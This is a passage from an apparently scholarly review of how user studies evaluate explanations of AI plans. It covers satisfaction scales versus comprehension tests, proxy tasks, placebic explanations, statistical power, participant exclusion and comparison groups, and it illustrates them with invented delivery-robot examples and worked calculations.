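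With the fuller vehicle display, the students seem to have become both better at detecting mistakes and more willing to agree. Their acceptance rate rose by 5 points, while their override rate barely changed, from 72 to 73 per cent. If they had only become more willing to agree, the usual model of sensitivity implies that their override rate would have fallen to about 63 per cent. The calculations on the screen apparently prevented that fall by helping them detect mistakes.

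In the 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, people overrode fewer bad recommendations when they saw more reasoning. The competence account can explain this result, but so can the extra time it takes to check a crowded display. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations which are hard to understand increase over-reliance.

The same goes for the flawed plans in He and colleagues' study. Their tidy structure may have made them look competent, but participants also had little reason to look closely. They earned 5 pence for each high-quality plan and another 5 for each correct result. At the study's rate of £8.10 an hour, 10 pence is worth about 44 seconds of work. Participants who could only read the plans couldn't earn the 10 pence by finding a flaw, because they had no way to fix it.

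An experiment could separate the accounts by comparing three groups. One would see a bare recommendation, another would also see reasons that a person can check, and the third would instead see an equally long and fluent text that contains nothing to check, such as a statement that the planner has weighed all the relevant factors. If people accept more bad plans with the empty text than with the bare recommendation, they are reading the text as a sign of competence. Varying the bonus within each group would show whether they also respond to the stakes. Recording how often people open the map or the road reports before they decide would also help, because acceptance alone doesn't show whether they checked the plan. *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021) similarly measured how often people verified the automation's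 advice.

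## What ratings and proxy tasks do and do not show

Researchers need a task with known answers and a good deal of each participant's time to count how many bad plans people override. A questionnaire takes a couple of minutes, so some studies of plan explanations only ask people what they think of an explanation. Others replace the real decision with a proxy task, a simpler test such as guessing an agent's next move. Both shortcuts save money, but the explanation that scores best on them may not be the one that helps people most in the real decision.

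### What a satisfaction score measures

Krarup and colleagues used the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, which Hoffman, Klein and Mueller designed for AI systems in general. After working with a system, people rate each statement on five levels from strong agreement to strong disagreement. The version in *Measures for explainable AI* (2023) has seven statements. Four appear below, with "planner" filled in as the system, next to an invented task that would check whether the person is right.

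| Statement on the scale | A task that would check it |
|---|---|
| From the explanation, I know how the planner works | Say what the robot will do if it has 3 units of charge left |
| The explanation seems complete | Name a fact behind the plan that the explanation left out |
| The explanation tells me how to use the planner | Enter a delivery for the school |
| The explanation shows me how accurate the planner is | Estimate how many of its next ten plans will work |

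The paper defines satisfaction as the degree to which users feel they understand the system well enough. Ines rated the sentence about the lid 7 out of 7. She could honestly have agreed that it seemed complete, because she had no way to notice that it left out the battery.

*Measures for explainable AI* warns that people may feel satisfied when their understanding is piecemeal or flawed. It treats tests of knowledge as a separate kind of measure, such as asking people to predict what a system will do, say how sure they are, and give a reason. The paper also has a checklist with almost the same wording as the satisfaction scale, but researchers who did not build the system use it to judge the explanation itself, not users' satisfaction.

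Ratings are still useful to designers. A correct explanation is useless if people skip it because they find it tiresome. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) criticize ratings in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, but accept that preference and trust may predict whether people will pay attention to an explanation at all. Ratings of separate statements can also show designers what to fix, since "too little detail" and "no use for my goals" call for different repairs. If two explanations teach people equally well, the designer may as well choose the one people prefer.

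### Two groups of ten in an imaginary warehouse

To find out what people ask about plans, Krarup and colleagues first showed fifteen participants videos of three plans. The participants asked 168 questions, and the researchers classed 151 of these as contrastive. In the largest group, 75 questions, participants asked why a plan used some action, which the researchers took to mean "rather than not using it". The participants may not have meant that. If Dina asks why the robot closes its lid, she probably wants to know what closing it achieves, and she won't learn that from a search for a plan in which the lid stays open.

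For the main user study, the researchers randomly divided 20 volunteers into two groups. All participants imagined working in a warehouse and asked questions about a plan for its robots. Each question produced an alternative plan, and participants continued until they felt they understood the original plan or had learned all they could from the tool.

| | Highlighted comparison (10 people) | Plain comparison (10 people) |
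|---|---|---|
| What each question produced | Both plans, with differences in colour and costs highlighted | Both plans side by side |
| Average time | 24.2 minutes | 21.1 minutes |
| Average number of questions | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| Median of all ratings, out of 5 | 4 ("somewhat agree") | 3 ("neutral") |

(The paper prints the scale the other way round, with 5 as "strongly disagree", but its interpretation of the medians fits only the order in the table.)

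Both groups received the alternative plan, so the study tested the highlighting, not whether a contrastive explanation is better than none. The neutral median still matters because people could keep asking for as long as they liked, so some members of the plain group must have stopped without being satisfied.

The paper reports a p-value of about 0.0000001 for the difference, which is surprisingly small for a study of 20 people. It is consistent with a test that treated each person's eight answers as independent, giving about 160 in total. But someone who likes an explanation tends to agree with most of the statements about it, so eight answers from one person provide far less evidence than one answer from each of eight people. The highlighting may well have pleased people more, but the p-value makes the evidence look much stronger than it is.

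Krarup and colleagues say they used the ratings to evaluate how well people understood the plans, but they never tested it. No participant had to answer a factual question about the plan, predict a step or find a fault. A few such questions would have added little time to a session of more than 20 minutes.

The comments come from the group with highlighting, which answered four open questions in writing. One question asked how contrastive explanations help, which assumes that they do. One participant reported having "no problem understanding the plan thanks to the system". Others wanted to know the rules behind the plan or the logic that led to an action, and one expected "an argument for the usage of one thing over anything else". A contrastive explanation is meant to supply that argument, but the tool supplied only two plans and their costs, so people could see that an alternative was worse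 and still not know why. Dina would be in the same position if she learned that the market road uses more charge but not that it climbs a hill.

### Feeling that one understands

Most people think they know how a zip works until they have to explain it, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) reports that Chromik and colleagues found the same illusion with explanations of AI systems in 2021. Participants, especially those who weren't experts in the subject, read explanations of single decisions and felt they understood the system, although the explanations were insufficient for that. They rated their understanding lower after taking a test.

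Questionnaire results can therefore depend on whether people answer before or after a test. A lower rating afterwards doesn't prove the first one was too high, since a hard test can make someone who knows the subject well less confident. Researchers need to compare each person's rating with their test score.

An explanation can also sound like a reason but contain no information. Psychologists call this a placebic explanation, after the placebo pill. An example for the delivery robot would be "The robot takes the river road because, given the roads and the battery, this is the best way to the clinic." Langer and colleagues introduced the idea in 1978, when they found that people accept an uninformative excuse if the inconvenience to them is small. They proposed that people examine a reason only when something prompts them to.

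Shymanski and colleagues describe several later experiments with AI systems. In one by Eiband and colleagues (2019), people considered a system that recommends healthy choices more trustworthy when it gave real explanations, and placebic (empty) explanations had the same effect. But in a study by Liu, placebic explanations increased trust only when people thought a human had given them.

Shymanski and colleagues ran the most useful experiment for comparing ratings with knowledge. Americans can start drawing their state pension, Social Security, at any age from 62 to 70. If they wait, they get larger monthly payments but fewer of them. The 189 participants chose the best starting ages for invented people whose lifespans they knew. The choice was harder for married couples, because one spouse's record can affect the other's payments.

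Everyone first practised on ten cases and saw the best ages after each answer. One group of 63 saw nothing else. Another also read placebic explanations, for instance that a starting age of 70 brings the most benefits in the long run. The last group read what the researchers call actionable explanations, which gave a reason people could reuse, for instance that someone with a short life ahead should start early to collect more payments. The researchers wrote both kinds themselves. All three groups then did ten new cases without help.

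In the test, people who had read actionable explanations missed the best age by 2.52 years on average, compared with 2.87 years for people without explanations and 3.05 for people with placebic ones. Actionable explanations were significantly better than placebic ones (p = 0.0025). Their advantage over no explanation is less certain because it was significant for the bonus people earned (p = 0.036) but not for the error in years (p = 0.073).

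The table shows how far the actionable group was ahead of the placebic group on the test and in the ratings, in standard deviations so that the measures can be compared. The figure for the test was calculated from the published averages and test statistic.

| Measure | Lead of the actionable group |
|---|---|
| Accuracy in the test | 0.60 |
| "The explanations helped me" (three statements) | 0.30 |
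| Satisfaction with the practice section | 0.23 |
| Satisfaction with the agent | 0.04 |

Satisfaction with the agent was nearly identical, and Shymanski and colleagues conclude that surveys alone can't identify explanations that help people understand. The satisfaction score is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because only one of its three statements concerns the explanations. The other two concern how much people enjoyed the agent or working with it, and people can enjoy an agent without learning anything from it.

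The statements about whether the explanations had helped are more relevant, and the actionable group scored about 0.4 points higher on these on a seven-point scale. The difference was not significant (p = 0.09), but a rough 95 per cent confidence interval runs from just below zero to nearly one point, so participants may well have noticed that one kind of explanation was more helpful. If they did, the ratings showed it less clearly than the test did.

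Participants who made smaller errors also rated the explanations as more helpful (r = −0.32 between error and rating). They saw their error and bonus after every test answer and filled in the survey at the end, so they may have judged correctly that they had learned something, or they may simply have been pleased with their bonus. People's ratings of the robot scout are similarly ambiguous, since they rated it as more benevolent when they had made good decisions.

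Misleading explanations can cause more serious errors than high ratings for empty sentences. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times as much with misleading explanations as with truthful ones that revealed the bias.

### Guessing the machine's answer or giving one's own

Buçinca and colleagues tested proxy tasks directly by running two experiments with the same material. Participants saw 24 photographs of meals, and a simulated AI system judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients on each plate. It was right 75 per cent of the time. The system's explanation was a set of four similar plates for half of the photographs and a list of the main ingredients it had recognized for the rest. An attentive person could catch some of its mistakes from the ingredient lists, such as when it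 listed avocado and bacon for a plate of apples and beets.

In the proxy experiment, participants predicted what the system would decide. In the other experiment, participants saw the system's recommendation and decided for themselves whether the meal was over the limit.

People preferred and trusted the example plates more when they predicted the system's answer, but the ingredient lists more when they made their own decisions. When making their own decisions, however, they recognized the system's errors better with the example plates. A team that relied on the ratings from that task would have chosen the explanation that was worse for catching mistakes.

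Here, the proxy-task ratings would have led to the better choice, but only by luck, unless there is reason to expect people's preferences in one task to match their performance in another. Buçinca and colleagues argue that the two tasks demand different kinds of attention, because people must study an explanation to predict the system's answer but can judge whether a meal is fatty by looking at the photograph and glancing at the recommendation.

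The experiments also differed in what people were shown. People in the proxy task saw the true fat content of every meal, because the researchers wanted to test their knowledge of the system rather than of nutrition. They could therefore tell when the system was about to make a mistake. People who had to decide for themselves couldn't be given the answer. This difference may have caused part of the change in preference, so being asked to predict was not necessarily the only cause.

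The "actual" task was also not very close to real life, since the participants were online workers with no plans to eat the meals. Buçinca and colleagues also had people think aloud as they decided, and found that this may make them put in more effort than usual. A study can therefore change how people make a decision even when it tests the right one.

### From single answers to whole plans

Whether a test is a proxy depends on what the person has to do in practice. Predicting the next move was the proxy in the food study, but some people who work near a robot have to predict its next move as part of their job.

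| Person | Real decision | A test close to it |
|---|---|---|
| A worker who shares an aisle with the robot | Where to stand | Predict the robot's next move |
| A dispatcher | Whether to send the robot | Accept or reject good and bad plans under the usual time pressure |
| An engineer | What to change in the planning model | Find and correct a wrong rule |

The StarCraft II prediction scores are therefore more relevant to someone who has to anticipate the agent than to someone who has to decide whether to let it play. The closest evidence for the dispatcher comes from studies in which people approved or rejected plans, such as the ones with unmanned vehicles.

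One finding from the food and pension studies, that a person can like an explanation without learning much from it, probably applies to plans too, since nothing about it seems specific to single answers. Studies of planning have already found similar gaps. People rated the conversational interface more highly although it didn't significantly improve their plans, and the VizXP display raised comprehension scores without significantly increasing the number of repaired plans.

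Every step of a plan can have a good explanation even when the plan as a whole is impossible, a problem that single answers don't have. Suppose the planner's model leaves out the battery, and the plan is for the robot to drive to the clinic to deliver the medicine, return to the depot to collect the books, and drive to the school to deliver them. Each trip uses 4 or 5 units, which the battery can easily supply, so Dina could give all three explanations full marks. But the trips use 13 units in total, and the battery holds 10. In a study that collects a rating after each step, the ratings would not show that the plan is impossible.

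Reading a plan also takes longer than looking at a photograph. In the proxy experiment with meals, sessions averaged seven minutes, which leaves well under 20 seconds for each picture. If people skip explanations that take too much work to read, the gap between a proxy task that forces them to read and a real decision that doesn't could be wider for plans. Nobody has measured this with the same plans in both kinds of task.

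On the other hand, satisfaction may matter more for a planner that people can question. A person gets only one explanation of a meal, whereas Dina can keep asking about other roads, and she will ask more if she finds the answers worthwhile. In the warehouse study, people who saw highlighted comparisons asked an average of 5.1 questions, and the others asked 3.7. With ten people in each group, the difference could be chance, but it suggests that more pleasant explanations could lead to better plans by encouraging people to ask more questions. A researcher could check this by recording the questions, the ratings and the quality of the final plan in the same study.

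### Language-model explanations in the style people ask for

Language models can easily rewrite an explanation in many styles, and recent work has tested whether people like the results. In *Mind the Prompt* (Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues, 2026), a planning program assigns jobs on a building site to three robots and a worker, and a language model explains the plan. Another program chooses the explanation's tone, level of detail and format to suit the reader's expertise and estimated attention.

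The 32 participants read an explanation and rated its style. They then picked the style they wanted and received a second explanation in that style. They did the same for a plan in agriculture.

Participants were not reliably happier when they got what they had asked for. With the building plan, nine of the 15 AI experts scored the second explanation higher for format and only one scored it lower. Among the 13 non-experts, six raised their score for the amount of detail and six lowered it. Of the four experts in finance and management, three lowered their score for tone and none raised it. People also understood the styles differently from how the program applied them. Of the 19 who received a "high detail" explanation of the building plan, 12 described it as a summary.

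Most participants said that the second explanation had helped them understand the solution better, and Vázquez and colleagues conclude that adaptive explanations improve understanding. The study doesn't support that conclusion, because it didn't test understanding and everyone read the adapted explanation after another explanation of the same plan. A second reading would probably have helped even if the style had stayed the same.

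In a further study, five computer scientists read all 72 explanations and guessed the intended audience. They were right about 50 per cent of the time for the building plan and 62 per cent for the agricultural one, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing among the three audiences. But they recognized only 37 and 23 per cent of the explanations meant for non-experts. Vázquez and colleagues suspect that terms such as "Pareto optimality" made these sound technical.

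Participants answered questions about style and how well they felt they understood, so even a perfect score would have shown only that the explanations sounded right for their readers. If the language model had written that a robot would install the wiring when the plan gave that job to the worker, the sentence could still have been casual, brief and suitable for a beginner, and the mistake could have gone unnoticed.

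### Directions to a hidden treasure

Ratings sometimes agree with how well people perform. In *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty*, Zhou, Besch and colleagues (2026) asked 50 people to write directions to a treasure on 24 maps. The writers saw the whole map, but the people who would follow the directions could see only the squares around them.

People wrote all 1,200 explanations, and the researchers used a simulated explorer only to rank them. A language model translated each explanation into guidance for the explorer. The explanation's score depended on how often the explorer reached the treasure, how short its path was, and how often it had to go back to the directions for new guidance. The researchers used these scores to select a good, a medium and a bad explanation for each map. Then they had 50 new people rate the selected explanations for helpfulness, 50 search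 without directions, and 150 search with them.

People with directions needed about 8 fewer steps than people without them. Each improvement in quality, from bad to medium or from medium to good, saved nearly 4 more steps. The good directions also got much higher ratings than the medium ones, and the medium ones got much higher ratings than the bad ones.

The directions were probably easy to rate because the raters had the map in front of them and could trace a route to see whether it would work. Ines couldn't see the planner's rules when she rated the explanation of the lid. The bad directions could also be obviously bad, whereas placebic explanations are as fluent as real ones. And the agreement holds for averages. Better directions received higher ratings on every pair of maps, but the number of steps they saved varied from one pair to another.

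These explanations tell people how to reach the treasure, whereas most plan explanations are meant to tell them why the planner chose one route over another. Someone can follow "go up twice, then left" perfectly without knowing what is wrong with going right. Zhou and colleagues wanted to guide action, and the number of steps is the right measure for that.

Their maps would also suit a test of whether people know the reasons for a route, because the maps come in pairs that differ only in a small detail, such as an obstacle. Researchers could give one group directions for the first map and another group the same directions with the reason for each turn, then send everyone through the second map without help. The changed detail would separate people who knew the reasons from people who had only memorized the route. Before the second map, researchers could ask both groups how well they understood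 the first, to see whether people recognize when they have only memorized it.

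## How samples, comparison groups and participants limit the findings

A good test of understanding can still produce doubtful results if few people take it or if the groups differ in something besides the explanation, and an average score doesn't show either problem.

### How many people a study needs

In the VizXP study by Kumar and colleagues, 69.8 per cent of the people who saw corrections in pictures and text repaired their plans, compared with 62.7 per cent of those who saw text alone. An improvement of about seven percentage points would be useful to a designer, but the difference was not statistically significant.

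Statistical power is the probability that a study will produce a significant result if a difference of a given size really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80 per cent, which means accepting that one study in five will miss a real difference of that size. To compare two percentages, p₁ and p₂, at the 5 per cent level with 80 per cent power, each group needs roughly n people:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

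The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent threshold and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. With VizXP's repair rates, the numerator is 7.84 × 0.445 = 3.49 and the denominator is 0.071² = 0.00504, so each group needs about 700 people. The study had 86 people in one group and 83 in the other. If pictures raise the repair rate by 7 percentage points, a study of that size has a power of about 16 per cent and will miss the benefit about five times out of six.

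An effect half as large takes four times as many people to detect, because the sample-size formula squares the difference. *Vid2Real HRI* (2024), a study of how people perceive a robot in videos, estimates that 22 people would be enough to compare a robot that uses both body language and speech to a baseline robot, but that comparing body language to speech would take 6,902. Two ways of presenting the same explanation will probably also differ less than an explanation and none, so studies that compare formats tend to need the most people.

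Researchers should choose the sample size before the study, based on the smallest difference that would matter. For example, if a display must raise repairs from 60 to 75 per cent to be worth building, about 150 people per group is enough. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) made such a calculation for people's preferences among AI systems. The calculation gave minimum group sizes of 37 and 30, and the study recruited 50 people for each group. It found no strong, consistent preferences, and the advance calculation makes this finding more informative than the same result from a smaller study.

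The same paper also defends its sample size by citing a median of 20 participants, and a 75th percentile of 46, for user studies at leading venues such as CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. This is a weaker argument, because a sample can be larger than usual and still be too small for the question. A study with 50 people per group could reliably detect a difference of about 25 points in repaired plans, but not one of 7.

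Small samples are a problem in other fields too. *Statistical Reliability of 10 Years of Cyber Security User Studies (Extended Version)* (2020) found that most samples had fewer than 100 participants. Even if each study had used its whole sample for a single test, almost none would have reached the recommended power to detect small effects.

### Missed effects, inflated effects and repeated answers

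A null result from a small study, such as VizXP's, is weak evidence that an explanation doesn't work. *Are We Generalizing from the Exception?* (2025), a study of conversation with artificial agents, rightly warns that its own null results may come from low sensitivity. With 188 participants in three groups, it had a calculated statistical power of 63 per cent, and it would have needed at least 270 participants to reach 80 per cent.

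Kumar and colleagues expect their difference in repairs to become significant in a larger study if the percentages stay the same. Any difference other than zero becomes significant with enough people, but nobody knows whether the percentages will stay the same. A larger study could just as easily find that pictures help by 2 percentage points or do slight harm.

Researchers can argue that an explanation has no worthwhile effect only if their confidence interval excludes every worthwhile difference. Fouilhé and colleagues' comparison between conversation and templates comes closer to this than VizXP does, because the largest gain in its interval is small.

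When a small study does find a significant effect, its estimate is likely to be too large. Suppose again that pictures raise the repair rate by 7 points. In a study of VizXP's size, a difference has to reach about 14 points to be significant, so every significant estimate in favour of pictures would be at least twice the true effect, and the average would be about 18 points. Readers who see only the significant results would therefore think the display far more useful than it is. For the same reason, the gain in prediction from short causal explanations of the StarCraft II agent, measured in groups of 30, may be smaller in a larger experiment.

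Some studies appear larger than they are because each person answers many times. In the 2019 map study, 27 people judged up to 12 plans each, or 324 plans in all. If some people are careful and others careless, one person's answers tend to resemble each other, and each further answer adds less new information. A common approximation is:

effective number of answers = total answers / (1 + (answers per person − 1) × r)

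Here r is the correlation between two answers from the same person. If r were 0.3 in the map study, the 324 judgments would be equivalent to about 75 independent ones, and if r were 1, to only 27. Researchers can account for this by averaging each person's answers or using a statistical model that allows for differences between people. Treating the answers as independent makes p-values too small, as probably happened with the ratings in the warehouse study.

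The three tasks tested by Eifler and colleagues also share participants. The 300 runs came from 195 people, so a person who enjoys this kind of puzzle could raise the average in more than one task, and the three results are not three independent tests. (The paper adds that half of the participants completed all three tasks, which is impossible if there were only 300 runs.)

### Dropping people from one group

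Random assignment makes two groups alike on average, but researchers can undo this by removing people afterwards. Suppose an explanation has no effect, and each group has 40 engaged people who score 0.7 and 20 others who score 0.4. In the explanation group, those 20 never open an explanation, so the researcher drops them. That group now averages 0.7 and the comparison group 0.6, so the explanation appears to help.

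| Average score | Explanation group | No-explanation group |
|---|---|---|
| 40 engaged people | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 20 other people | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Everyone | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| After the filter | 0.7 | 0.6 |

The useless explanation now seems to raise scores by 0.1. The size of this error depends on how many people the researcher drops and how different they are:

false gap = share dropped × (average of those kept − average of those dropped)

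In the example, the false gap is 1/3 × 0.3 = 0.1. If only a tenth of the group had ignored the explanations, it would be 0.03.

Eifler and colleagues' 2022 study of goal conflicts also excluded people who never asked a question. The researchers did this "to obtain meaningful results", and also filtered for fluent English and for people who did not work through the study properly. Excluding people who asked nothing makes sense for testing whether explanations are useful, because those people never saw one. But they may also try fewer plans, and the researchers couldn't identify similar people in the other group, which could not ask questions. They recruited until each group had 50 runs per task, so the final numbers look balanced. The paper gives a dropout rate of 25 per cent among newcomers but no separate figure for this filter, so the size of the bias is unknown.

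Another imbalance may have made the explanations look less effective. Each group completed 150 runs, but the group without explanations had 87 people and the group with them had 108. People without explanations therefore averaged 1.7 runs each, compared with 1.4 for people with them, and so had more practice with the tool.

The usual remedy is to analyse everyone in the group to which the computer assigned them, whether or not they opened an explanation. This measures the effect of offering explanations, which is what a company needs to know before it adds them to its planner. Researchers can also estimate the effect on the people who use them:

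effect on users = difference between the full groups / share who use the explanations

Suppose the explanation does raise the average score of the 40 engaged people, from 0.7 to 0.79. The full explanation group then averages 0.66, which is 0.06 more than the other group. Dividing 0.06 by 2/3, the share of the group who engaged, gives 0.09, the true effect on those people. Dropping the 20 non-users would instead give a gap of 0.19. This calculation is valid only if the question button has no effect on people who ignore it. Researchers can exclude careless participants fairly by giving everyone the same quiz on the rules before the explanations appear.

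Kumar and colleagues also removed people after assignment, mostly because they had failed to write a first plan under the false rules. Someone who never managed a plan may not have absorbed the mistake that the explanation was meant to correct. But by then one group had worked with the pictures. The filter removed 14 of the 100 people in that group and 17 of the 100 who had text. If we put them back and count them as not having repaired their plans, the repair rates are 60 per cent with pictures and 52 per cent with text, with a p-value of about 0.25, so the filter doesn't change the conclusion here.

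Fouilhé and colleagues filtered both groups, keeping only people who had used the explanations at least once. That is fairer, but the two interfaces may still lead different kinds of people to use the explanations. Lay users in a pilot study often struggled to think of questions, so the researchers had the conversational interface suggest some. Someone who would ignore a menu of templates might click on a suggestion, and would then be kept in one group but not the other.

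### What the comparison group receives

Suppose a researcher tests the explanation "Take the river road, because it uses 4 units of charge and the market road uses 6." The meaning of a positive result depends on what the comparison group sees.

| Comparison | What those participants see | What a better score with the explanation would show |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | "Take the river road." | The explanation helps, for whatever reason |
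| Empty explanation | "Take the river road, because it is the best route for this delivery." | People benefit from its content |
| Same facts without reasons | "Take the river road. River road: 4 units. Market road: 6 units." | People benefit when someone connects the facts for them |
| Another format | The same costs and reason on a coloured map | The sentence works better than the map |

Even when a study compares people who get an explanation with people who get none, the cause of any benefit remains unclear, because the first group also has more to read and spends longer on the plan.

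Testing an empty explanation alongside the real one helps to separate these causes. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) reanalysed an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Compared with no explanation, heatmaps that highlighted the words behind a program's prediction raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, and heatmaps that highlighted random words raised it by 7. The confidence intervals overlap, so the real heatmaps may not have been better than the random ones. Perhaps any highlighting makes people read more carefully. Without the random version, the researchers would have credited the whole 10 points to the content of the explanation.

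Comparing an explanation with the bare facts matters especially for plans, because an explanation often contains information that people would otherwise lack. In Mercado's experiment with unmanned vehicles, the reasons included facts such as the vehicles' speed, so a table of speeds might have helped just as much. People can see for themselves that 4 is less than 6, but they would probably gain more from an explanation that connects the facts in a plan with 40 steps.

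Researchers can also easily choose a comparison that the new method is bound to beat. Suh, Hurley and colleagues reviewed tests of explainable AI in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025). In many of these tests, participants only said whether something was explainable, or chose between the new explanation and a clearly worse one, for example one with grammatical errors.

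A study that used all four comparisons in the table would need five groups. At 150 people each, that is 750 participants, so researchers often have to choose the comparison that matters most for their question.

### Who takes part, and in which tasks

Eifler and colleagues write that the ideal study would use experts, but that experts are hard to recruit for basic research on a technology that isn't yet in use. They recruited crowd workers instead to get a large sample, and chose Prolific because it suits long and complex tasks. Suh and colleagues criticize the common use of students to test explanations meant for pilots, doctors or security specialists. They also found studies with only two or three experts, and studies that did not disclose how participants were related to the researchers. Some of those participants may have been friends inclined to respond favorably.

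Studies of newcomers could overstate or understate how much explanations help experts. Fouilhé and colleagues collected their question types by interviewing people at a manufacturing company who were due to use a planning system, but tested the interface on lay people planning a family's day. They suspect that experts would ask more complex questions and so benefit more from the conversation. But a dispatcher with ten years' experience already knows that the battery can't cover both deliveries, so an explanation of that conflict would teach her nothing, though an explanation of a conflict she rarely meets might still help her.

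Study participants can also have clearer goals than people doing real work. Fouilhé and colleagues' participants knew the highest possible utility and were told if they reached it. They could earn up to £5 on top of a base payment of £4.20. Someone planning her own day has no such target, and if an explanation helps her change her mind about what matters, a fixed score won't measure that benefit.

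Most studies use many people but few tasks. Of the nine other user studies of plan explanations that Eifler and colleagues list, six used one kind of task, two used two kinds and one used four. A hundred runs on one delivery problem are good evidence about that problem but not about others, as the mixed results from Eifler and colleagues' own three tasks show.

The choice of tasks can also exclude an important case. Eifler and colleagues motivate their method with a goal that seems important until it turns out to be a bottleneck that rules out many other goals. But they tried to avoid such bottlenecks in their tasks to make them challenging enough, so the study provides little evidence about the situation in which a single answer might help the most. Answers might also help less in that situation, because people may find an obvious bottleneck on their own.

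Short studies don't measure how people's behavior changes as they get used to a planner. Fouilhé and colleagues gave participants up to 10 minutes of practice and 15 minutes for the main task. Over several months, users might get better at asking questions, or they might stop reading the answers because the plans usually work.

In some experiments, the researchers wrote the explanations themselves, as Chen and colleagues did for the robot with two grippers and Shymanski and colleagues did for the pension task. This gave them control over the wording and ensured that each explanation was correct. A program that writes explanations will sometimes get them wrong, so its users may benefit less.

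### How rarely researchers test explanations with people

Many explanation methods are not tested in user studies. Suh and colleagues worked with a librarian to search Scopus, a research database, and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Of these, 253 had terms in their titles or abstracts that suggested human evaluation. The researchers read these 253, excluded 16 as off topic, and found that 128, or 0.7 per cent of the 18,254, had tested their explanations on people.

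The true share is probably higher. The search looked for phrases such as "user test" and "human evaluation", but not "user study", which Eifler and colleagues and Kumar and colleagues both use in their abstracts. It also excluded workshop papers and missed tests that weren't mentioned in the title or abstract. Suh and colleagues respond that even if they had missed nine out of ten tests, the share would be only 7 per cent.

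The larger review cites smaller ones that found higher rates of user testing. Nauta and colleagues found that about one in five of 300 papers from major AI conferences included an evaluation with users. Wells and Bednarz found some user testing in 8 of 25 papers on explaining reinforcement learning. These figures are probably more accurate for the papers they cover, but they still mean that most methods went untested with users. In the larger review, 13 of the 128 papers that tested people did not report how many took part.

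Researchers often use technical measures instead of user studies. In *Ontological Foundations for Contrastive Explanatory Narration of Robot Plans*, Olivares-Alarcos, Foix and colleagues (2025) describe a program that compares two robot plans and puts the differences into words. They tested it against an older algorithm on several planning tasks and found that the new program left out repetitive information, which made its explanations quicker to communicate. Shorter explanations are an advantage, but this measure can't show whether a reader understands why one plan is better.

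### How much room there was to help

A study can have enough people and a good comparison group and still find no benefit because people were already doing almost as well as they could. Guo and colleagues therefore propose comparing people's actual gain with the largest gain an explanation could produce. This requires researchers to specify the possible actions, the possible states of the world, how likely each state is, and how many points each action earns in each state.

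Suppose the river road floods on 30 per cent of mornings. Dina earns 10 points if she sends the robot down it when it is dry and 0 if it is flooded. She always earns 6 for choosing the market road. The reports on her screen are enough to tell whether the river road is flooded, but they are tedious to read.

| Who decides | Average points |
|---|---|
| Someone who ignores the reports and always takes the river road | 7.0 |
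| Dina without an explanation | 7.8 |
| Dina with an explanation | 8.3 |
| An ideal decision-maker who uses everything in the reports | 8.8 |

The last row is the benchmark (0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8). The first is the baseline, the best anyone can do without looking at the particular case. Guo and colleagues define three quantities from such figures:

theoretic value = benchmark − baseline = 8.8 − 7.0 = 1.8

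human-complementary value = benchmark − the best score available from people's unaided decisions = 8.8 − 7.8 = 1.0

behavioural value = people's score with the explanation − their score without it = 8.3 − 7.8 = 0.5

Here, the best way to use Dina's unaided decisions is to follow them, which gives a score of 7.8. The explanation therefore achieved half of the remaining possible improvement. If Dina had already scored 8.7 unaided, even a perfect explanation could have added only 0.1, and the researcher would have needed a very large sample to detect it.

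The benchmark doesn't depend on the explanation. A program computes an explanation from the case and its own prediction, so an ideal decision-maker who has both could work out the explanation and would gain nothing from reading it. Explanations help real people because people can't extract everything from the raw information, or don't have time to.

Guo and colleagues applied this method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people judged whether product reviews were positive or negative. The explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. In the reanalysis, most of the explanations contained almost no useful information beyond what people's unaided decisions already reflected. If Bansal and colleagues had first tested a few people without explanations, they could have predicted that there was little to gain.

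Conversation added only 0.3 points to the average score with templates. A lack of room for improvement can't explain this small gain, because people with templates averaged 20.5 out of 27, which left 6.5 points to gain.

Applying the method to plans takes some care. Goal conflicts follow from the rules of the task, so an ideal decision-maker who knew the rules could find them without help. But a model-difference explanation may give people a rule they have never seen, such as that planes fly only between hubs. Even an ideal decision-maker would benefit from that explanation unless the rule was already on the screen.
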